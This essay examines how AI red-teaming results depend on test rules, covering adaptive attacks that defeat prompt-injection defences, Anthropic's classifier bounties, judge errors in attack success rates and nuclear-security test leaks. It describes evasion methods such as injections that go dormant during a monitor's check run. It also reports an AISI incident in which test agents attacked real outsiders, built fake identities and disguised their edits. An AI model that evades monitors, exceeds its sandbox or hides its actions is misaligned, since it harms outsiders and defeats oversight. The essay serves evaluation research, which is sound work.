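To find out how much a rule has hidden, someone has to repeat the test without it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, typically using static attack sets or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

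The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues all follow the same loop. A program proposes an attack, scores how close it came to working, keeps the more promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. In one version, the attacker is a language model trained on its scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. Neither idea was new, and they stress that existing methods were enough once someone had tuned them to the particular defence.

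One of the 12 defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any text from an untrusted source to keep an AI agent on its task. The team tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks with prompt injections. AgentDojo's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one successful attack, the injected text presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request could not help much.

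Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. The success rate of attacks against it rose from a reported 2% to 96%. A third, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The attack program beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it worked. With a full description, the program learned to write injections that stayed inactive during the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time. A rule that keeps testers from learning how the defence works would have hidden that difference, even though real attackers could read the paper.

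The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of the same scenarios. Hundreds of people had a chance to find each answer, so this does not show that a typical person is better than the program. The rules also rewarded short attacks, though a criminal has little reason to care about length. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest on each challenge won $200.

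Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. They assumed a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. The attacking program also had access to each filter's confidence that it had caught an attack, which an outsider normally would not have. But they kept some of the usual rules, taking the attackers' goals from HarmBench, AgentDojo and similar lists. They accept that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. They chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so the results are not an estimate for all published defences.

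Work in 2026 has extended their findings beyond academic prototypes. In February the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a given field.

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, and that in image recognition only training that keeps generating new attacks had produced real robustness. OpenAI's self-play training also keeps generating new attacks, and it made GPT-5.6 much harder for GPT-Red to attack.

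Loosening a rule does not always help the attacker. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three conversational attacks on a small Llama model, with at most seven turns and three retries per turn. When they gave the model simulated tools, the success rate of one attack rose from 51% to 56%, but the other two fell, from 91% to 78% and from 76% to 55.5%. They suspect that using tools interrupts the slow persuasion those two attacks depend on. With tools, the attack that improved succeeded on 42 requests where it had failed without them, but failed on 32 where it had succeeded. Testing a model without the tools it will have in use can therefore give the wrong success rate and point the developer to the wrong weaknesses.

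Letting the attacker delete failed exchanges clearly did help. In Dou and Yang's tests, this removed the model's refusals from the conversation, and one attack's success rate rose from 65% to 76%. Most of the newly successful attempts had used a deletion. Real users can get much the same effect by opening a new chat.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check a user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Attackers in Anthropic's first two tests of the filters worked under different rules and got different results.

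*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first test, a private bounty programme. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active. They had two months to find a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic speaks of "over 3,000 hours".

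None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but this depended heavily on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, while Anthropic's blog post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), counts only methods that got detailed answers to all ten. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), requires only "a majority" of the questions. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, so by this loosest definition the same bounty produced at least nine universal jailbreaks.

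Sharma and colleagues had good reasons not to treat those nine as successes for the attackers. Many high-scoring answers were very long, or answered a milder version of the question, and were probably less useful than their scores suggest. When the graders required as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report answered more than five questions.

Another report had seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had detected harmful content, and did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of the filter, though the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

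The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a practical product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 183 people who attacked the prototype had not attacked this version. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters. The thousands of hours of human attack and the low refusal rate therefore describe different systems. Anthropic explains this openly, but a reader who sees only those two figures could easily assume they describe the same one.

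The second test was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anyone could enter, and an automatic grader showed participants immediately whether an answer had passed. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

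Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, starting with Valen Tagliabue. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, competing as a team, won the prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline universal because it needed parts of one answer and some changes between questions. Andres Aldana did not use a universal method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

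Before Anthropic confirmed the universal jailbreak, The Decoder reported that someone had "managed to bypass all the security mechanisms" and quoted an Anthropic researcher saying that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found". Both statements were correct at the time. Anthropic's later *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". This seems to confuse the private bounty, in which none was found, with the public challenge.

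Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours for the public challenge, but this counts only the 339 participants who passed at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic chose the smaller group to focus on people with some skill, but the lower figure makes its filters look easier to break.

The two tests do not show that the filters had become weaker, because their conditions differed. The public attackers had fewer questions, all on one subject, and much faster feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check a weapons recipe only by trying to follow it, and that in normal use the company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters. The private bounty had more demanding rules for attackers, and its prototype was unusually strict.

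### What the bounty missed

Later tests show more directly how much a bounty can miss. Cunningham and colleagues report that further attacks on a version of the older design produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Probably none of those searches would have fit into the students' two hours. The only universal jailbreak against a new filter, which reads both sides of the conversation together, took 100 hours to find.

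The team then built a cheaper version of the new filter. Participants in another bounty sent 569,000 queries to it without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, though it took them "substantial effort and automated tools". The bounty's results alone would have made the system look stronger than it was. The paper does not separate the effects of the experts' skill, tools and freedom, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

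Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break the final version of Anthropic's system. They found no universal jailbreak and only one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail. The older design had 13 of these in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. The new system is probably harder to break, but this count alone is fairly weak evidence of that.

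### Contests and expert attackers

Public contests attract people a developer would never think to invite, but their organisers usually design the targets as puzzles. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025. Players had to beat 11 chatbots and similar systems, for instance by getting one to reveal private performance reviews. About 98% of active players solved the first puzzle and 34% solved the last.

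These percentages depend on which players are counted. The organisers called players active if they had solved at least one puzzle, so a figure close to 100% for the easiest one was almost guaranteed. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first puzzle and 15% solved the last. Of the 170 who tried the last puzzle, 44% solved it.

Players in such a contest also know that somebody designed each puzzle to have a solution, which gives them a reason to keep trying that real attackers lack. But the contest let players choose their own methods. Some solved the last puzzle without a feature that the organisers had expected them to need, and Bozdemir and colleagues accepted this because they graded only the outcome.

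Contests can also produce very large counts of vulnerabilities. AISI reports that a red-teaming exercise on AI agents, which it ran with the company Gray Swan, identified 62,000. That count shows that the agents were easy to attack, but not whether players found many different attacks or repeated a few, since players who find a trick that works have every reason to reuse it.

The time AISI's own experts need to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

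The increase did not apply to every kind of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said that the same model might take about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects. If a test's forbidden goals all come from those subjects, the model's safeguards will look much stronger than they are elsewhere.

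More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's red team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably describes the same test. It reports that a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent, so choosing the attackers' goals did not protect the model in this case.

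The six hours AISI took don't show how long a criminal would take, because AISI's staff are specialists. In an earlier test of biological safeguards, they also had help that no criminal would get. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Hours of human work are also becoming a less useful measure, because a few hours of an expert's time can include a great deal of machine work. The Star describes the team using a custom program to send a model thousands of automated prompts.

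### Why testers accept rules

Without common rules, researchers cannot easily compare results. Nasr and colleagues had to test each defence on the benchmark its inventors had used, and they warn readers not to rank the defences by the results. If two attack programs target the same model with the same 50 requests and 100 attempts, the one with the higher score is probably better, at least at that task.

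Cost is another reason. The string-finding program GCG normally uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string. Large groups of human testers are expensive too, especially if each needs 27 hours or more.

Safety can justify rules that make the test less realistic. Anthropic gave its bounty hunters weapons questions whose answers were not dangerous, which was sensible because 405 outsiders would see the questions. But a question that is safe to hand out may differ from the one a real attacker would ask. Sharma and colleagues also recommend questions that "malicious actors would need answered", and found that some of their questions were much harder to get answered than others.

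The law also sets limits. A developer can authorize attacks on its own model but not on other people's computers. In July 2026, AISI discovered that an AI agent under test had attacked computers belonging to outsiders.

### The test that reached real people

AISI tested how well AI agents could break into a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking. Human attackers can use the internet, so a test without it might have underestimated what the models could do.

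In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore left the simulation in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

The worst incident involved an open-source software project, into which an agent tried to slip harmful code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them to run malicious code, and left notes that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

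CyberScoop compared the episode with earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but AISI emphasised that its agent had not escaped. AISI had not blocked access outside the range, nor had it told the agent to avoid social engineering or to keep its attacks inside the range. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the range. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain what happened.

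AISI also had no system for monitoring its agents live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July only because unusual data was leaving the system. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Access to the open internet did reveal something AISI had not seen before, a model targeting real people with social engineering. A closed range would have had no real people in it. At first AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up report in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

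But AISI probably did not need to expose strangers to learn this. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out similar attacks on software projects in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In another safe method, from Dou and Yang, testers give the model fake versions of dangerous tools and record whether it tries to use them. A model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation, so these methods can't replace every realistic test, but they can at least show whether a model is likely to misbehave, before anyone connects it to the internet.

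AISI has since decided to require testers to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring, finer control over what agents can reach, and checks that a task has a solution. These rules will make its tests somewhat less like a real attack, but they should help protect outsiders who never agreed to take part.

### How strong is the evidence of drift?

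Showing that AI red teams are drifting toward rule-bound attacks requires evidence of change over time, but most of the evidence describes only the present. The evidence also differs considerably between academic research, developers' internal work and open contests.

The case is strongest for academic papers that propose defences. Nasr and colleagues describe reusing a fixed set of known attacks as "now common practice". They consider this testing "strictly worse" than comparable work on image recognition a decade earlier, when researchers had learned to adapt their attacks to each defence. If they are right, researchers moved away from that practice when they turned to language models. They give many examples but do not count how many papers used adaptive attacks each year.

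Papers that propose attacks have moved the other way, giving attackers more freedom in their methods. Their programs now revise their attempts, imitate long conversations and sometimes attack models that can use tools. The goals have changed much less. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues, and Dou and Yang all took forbidden requests from HarmBench, which dates from 2024.

Developers' published accounts of their own work show little sign of weaker attacks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new rounds with its latest attack programs.

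OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how well Astra would resist someone who had spent a week studying it. Most internal red teaming is unpublished, and a company that stopped trying a difficult kind of attack would not have to tell anyone. The public record gives no good reason to think that developers' red teams have become more rule-bound, but such a change could easily go unreported.

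Open contests have always had artificial rules, such as points for short attacks, so it makes little sense to say they have drifted. Their players do at least adapt to the defences they face.

The evidence therefore supports the complaint that researchers too often test the defences they propose against attackers who are not allowed to respond, but not the broader complaint of general drift. Developers could make their own red teaming easier to judge by reporting how many of the attacks on each new model came from an old list and how many the testers wrote after studying that model's defences.

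## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

When soldiers fire blanks at each other, someone has to decide who would have died. For a long time this was an umpire's job, and umpires can be mistaken or pressured. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the control cell counted only four ships as sunk because the exercise needed a fleet. AI red teams have a similar problem, because a model's answer does no visible damage during a test. A person or a program has to judge whether it would have helped an attacker.

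### What the lasers settled

Lasers have taken over much of this work at the National Training Center. They are part of MILES, a system built on technology from the 1970s and 1980s. Each beam identifies the shooter, the weapon and the ammunition. If it reaches a sensor, the target's equipment draws a random number and looks up the result in a table of casualty probabilities. In MILES, a rifle can kill a commander standing in the hatch of an armoured personnel carrier but can't destroy the carrier.

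Whether a beam reached a sensor is a matter of fact, so it is much harder to dispute than an umpire's opinion. But the equipment still uses chance and a table of probabilities to decide outcomes, as the early Prussian war games did with dice and tables. If a probability in the table is wrong, the error affects every exercise that uses it.

A laser beam is also a poor copy of a bullet. C4ISRNET's *New military simulations for shooting, trench war, drones unveiled* points out that the beam travels in a straight line, while a real projectile drops. An expert quoted in NTSA's *Training and Simulation* (2023) says that a leaf or a raindrop can disturb the beam and that a cardboard box will stop it. A soldier who survives training by hiding behind a bush learns a habit that could kill him in a war.

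The U.S. Army's *Live Training Modernization to be discussed at AUSA* says that MILES covers only direct fire, which leaves out mortars. Staff can mark where the shells would land, but soldiers see the markers and move away, a warning they would not get in combat. The expert in the NTSA article says that 55% of a brigade's combat power cannot take part. The article covers the competition to replace MILES, and the competing vendors had an interest in a high number. Still, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, confirms that the Army wants the successor to cover weapons and effects that the MILES lasers do not simulate. It lists 12 types of engagement, including indirect fire, thrown objects and guided weapons.

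### From a forbidden goal to a percentage

To calculate an attack success rate, testers choose forbidden goals, write attacks and collect the model's answers. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then decides whether each attack worked. The rate is the percentage of attacks judged successful, and mistakes can occur at every step.

Some forbidden goals are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published list of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the AI companies' rules would forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Yet the study that introduced the list reported attack success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow that policy.

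Some test requests are impossible to fulfill, and others repeat each other. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a request for a cancer diagnosis "based on these symptoms" that listed no symptoms. In AdvBench, a popular list of 520 requests, 24 asked how to make a bomb, so a model with that one weakness would be counted as failing many times.

An attack can obscure what the model is being asked to do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 AdvBench requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small models, and translated the answers back. They read the 50 answers selected for one model, Vicuna, and found that in 31 of them it had translated the request into English instead of carrying it out.

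The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. By this standard, the translation attack worked 96.0% of the time across the three models. Its success rate was 62.7% when judged by a trained classifier and 2.7% when judged by a language model that followed Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions. Among eight attacks, it ranked first under the phrase search and the classifier but last under the language model. But the classifier was stricter than the language model on an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, with success rates of 0% and 37.3% respectively.

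Souly and colleagues designed their instructions to catch answers that comply but are useless. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that gets 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75. A vague and unconvincing answer scores 0, just like a refusal.

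"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared several judges with the median ratings of five paid human labellers on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the paper's own method. The labellers were not weapons experts and did not need to be, because anyone with internet access could answer the questions well within an hour.

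Judges can also reward tone over content. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, a response includes cackling, swearing and a promise to help, but then just repeats the request in pieces. Two existing judges gave it full marks. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting an answer in a fearful tone, with the same information, lowered its average rating by between 0.44 and 1.95 points. Padding raised the rating from two of the three models. Errors in reasoning lowered ratings more than a change of tone did, but for Llama 2, a sad tone lowered them more than half as much as bad reasoning. The models were rating general quality, so judges of harmfulness may behave differently.

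The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how often attacks really work. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge accepts) × a + (share of failures it accepts) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

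The judge's errors distort the measured success rate more as safeguards improve. Suppose 1% of attacks work, and the judge marks 90% of real successes and 5% of failures as successful. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and roughly five out of six reported successes will be failures. Someone should therefore read the answers marked as successful before the developer publishes the rate, which is easy when there are few of them.

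### Counting repeated attempts

The last step, turning verdicts into a rate, depends on what counts as one success. Many researchers count the share of goals that an attack achieved at least once, so the rate rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is where the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each came from.

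Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticise a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the string-finding program GCG. The paper's attack collected 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

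They also sent the list of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one answer passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, although with a different judge. Much of that jailbreak's score may therefore have come from repeated attempts. The list also included the question about dating apps, so some of the answers that passed were harmless.

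Repeating an attack also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will report success on 63% of goals after 100 attempts, even if the model never produces a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues saw something like this when they sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 100 times each. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100, the search for refusal phrases reported success on every request, the classifier on 80% and the language model on 50%. A team member who read the answers found successes on roughly 42%, by an informal standard. Repetition did expose real failures, but the search for refusal phrases reported more than twice as many as the human reader found.

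*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but would succeed all ten times only 35% of the time. The right rule depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone using a chatbot directly can keep asking until it complies, whereas someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant may get only one chance and needs an attack that works reliably.

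### Why attempts are not independent

An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the next attempt, but has no chance if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account. If an attacker sends the same message to a model that always gives the same answer, 100 attempts are no better than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many different answers the attempts produced.

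Goals also differ in difficulty. If ten goals each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker should achieve about six of them after 100 attempts at each. If one goal has a 10% chance and the other nine have none, the average is still 1%, but the attacker can never achieve more than one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks with 1,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. One attack only changes letters and capitals at random. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, it did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attack program. By the fifteenth it was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Testers who stopped after one attempt would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the more dangerous attack.

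Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from the first 100. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula above gave predictions that were off by 12 percentage points on average, and almost always too low. If a request had failed in all of the first 100 attempts, its predicted chance of ever succeeding was zero.

They did much better by estimating how the chance of success varies across requests, using a family of curves called Beta distributions. The share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved then shrinks according to

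share left after N attempts = share left after n attempts × (n / N)^α

where α comes from the data. If 20% of the goals are left after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% will be left after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. It still treats attempts at the same goal as independent, so it describes an attacker who repeats one method blindly, and some of the measured successes may be the judges' mistakes.

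It is also unclear how far beyond the data such predictions hold. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), earlier research had found that jailbreak success follows a power law, a similarly regular curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this and finds no clean power law. Feng and colleagues' predictions held up when extended ten times further than their data, but that is little reason to trust a prediction for a million attempts.

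### When nothing works

Suppose that none of *n* attempts succeeds. The success rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to limit it is to find the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 failures, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 3% per attempt. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

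The bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. If each of the 569,000 queries in Anthropic's later bounty had been an independent attempt to find a universal jailbreak, the bound would be about one in 190,000, yet experts outside the bounty found some. More queries from the same participants would have lowered the bound without making it any more relevant to those experts' attacks, just as a brigade would not learn how it would cope with mortars by fighting more laser battles.

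### Does a jailbreak damage the model's competence?

A jailbreak that overcomes a model's refusal may also make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic requests to GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They then applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so that any change in its answers would reflect competence rather than willingness. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to make the answers worse.

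Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made Llama models refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the original models:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken model's accuracy is measured only on the questions it answered. PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts, lowered accuracy in mathematics by up to 92% of its original value, while showing the model many examples of answered questions lowered accuracy very little. Larger models did not generally lose less accuracy, even though the largest had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

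In May 2026, an Anthropic team reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The team tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, five from expert red-teaming organisations and eight from published work. The table shows averages over the five sets.

| Claude model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when jailbroken | Share of accuracy lost |
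|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 8% |

The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could guess some answers correctly, and the scores understate the damage. On one set, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82% to 55%, a loss of a third. If the questions had four options, guessing alone would earn 25%, and Haiku lost nearly half of its score above that level. Correcting for guessing makes little difference to Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, so it increases the difference between the two models' losses.

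The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Anthropic team used only jailbreaks that can be written without a second language model, which excluded PAIR, the jailbreak that reduced competence most in the 2025 tests. Most of the team's jailbreaks were ciphers, and stronger models lost less competence partly because they could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The team also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The results are good evidence that strong Claude models lose little competence under these jailbreaks, but they don't show that PAIR no longer reduces it.

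Results may also differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards worked as a biology research agent under nine of the jailbreaks, and its scores fell by 40% on average. The team had not fully adapted the jailbreaks to this kind of work, so a skilled attacker might see a smaller drop.

For a developer, the jailbreak that reduces a model's capability least matters more than the average one. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, got past Anthropic's deployed filters on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the filters. The Boundary Point result alone justifies the Anthropic team's advice that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

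### What a success rate has to state

A red team that only wants to prove a weakness exists does not need an attack success rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. But anyone who publishes a rate to show that a model is safe, or safer than another, should say who the attacker was, what budget they had, which goals they pursued, who judged the model's answers and how serious the successes were.

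Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reported a 90% success rate for their attack program against gpt-oss-120B. This is a fairly good example of reporting, because they state the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the source of the requests and the judge's standard. To trust the judge, a reader would also need its error rates for each model and each type of attack, since equal overall accuracy can hide the kind of bias that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

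Severity is the easiest of these to leave out. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting it separately from compliance, because a complete answer to a forbidden question may still do little harm. Souly and colleagues chose questions whose answers were easy to find online, so that publishing the results would be safe. A high score on their test shows that a jailbreak can get specific, convincing answers out of a model, but not that those answers contain anything a weapons maker couldn't find with a search engine.

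## Who supplies the adversary and who is warned

A carefully reported success rate can still be misleading if the defender employed the attackers or knew their plans in advance. Both have happened in American nuclear security, where armed guards defend weapons plants and power stations against mock attackers. Government inspectors investigated several cases, so the record is unusually detailed.

### Tipped-off guards at Y-12

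The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In 2003 its guards worked for a private company, Wackenhut Services. A live test of the guards cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few to check the results.

On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and eventually asked the inspector general of the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the plant, to investigate. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two members of the guard force who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected what they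 did or told others to do. But when the inspectors watched the same simulations, they saw that a guard could tell from certain events which attack was under way. After the first attack, word of the order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower ranks.

The inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them. The site wanted realistic data for its security plan, so a false victory could have left weaknesses in it. The manager noticed the problem only because he had a prediction to compare with the result.

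The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had been leaking details of tests since the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. The leaks included which building and wall the attackers would go for, their target, and whether they would stage a diversion. Guards had reportedly followed the attackers on their tour of the buildings and parked trucks to use as cover, and managers had replaced less prepared guards with better ones. Some guards had disabled their laser equipment by taking out the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

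The inspectors found these accounts "credible and compelling" but had no documents to support them. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards to defend the most vulnerable areas, which tests also focused on, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. This could explain some of the accounts, but not the tampering with the lasers, which one of the employees said had happened years earlier.

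Wackenhut also helped plan the tests in detail, and its fee depended partly on an evaluation of its performance. The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between the planners and the guards, and asked DOE to consider whether one contractor should do both jobs.

Y-12 had another leak nine years later. After a real intrusion in July 2012, DOE sent inspectors to examine the guard force. Late on 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test, with its answers, in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had sent the test to the company that ran the plant so it could check the questions for accuracy. The company passed it to the guard contractor, where an officer emailed it to the shift captains to help them prepare their guards. He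 warned them that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to be holding the questions during an audit.

The contractor's staff said nobody had meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this but had no direct evidence against it. The leak also happened because federal officials often lacked the detailed knowledge to check such a test themselves, so the inspectors turned to the people whose guards were about to take it. Outside testers of AI models face a similar difficulty, because the developer usually knows the model best.

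### Wackenhut on both sides

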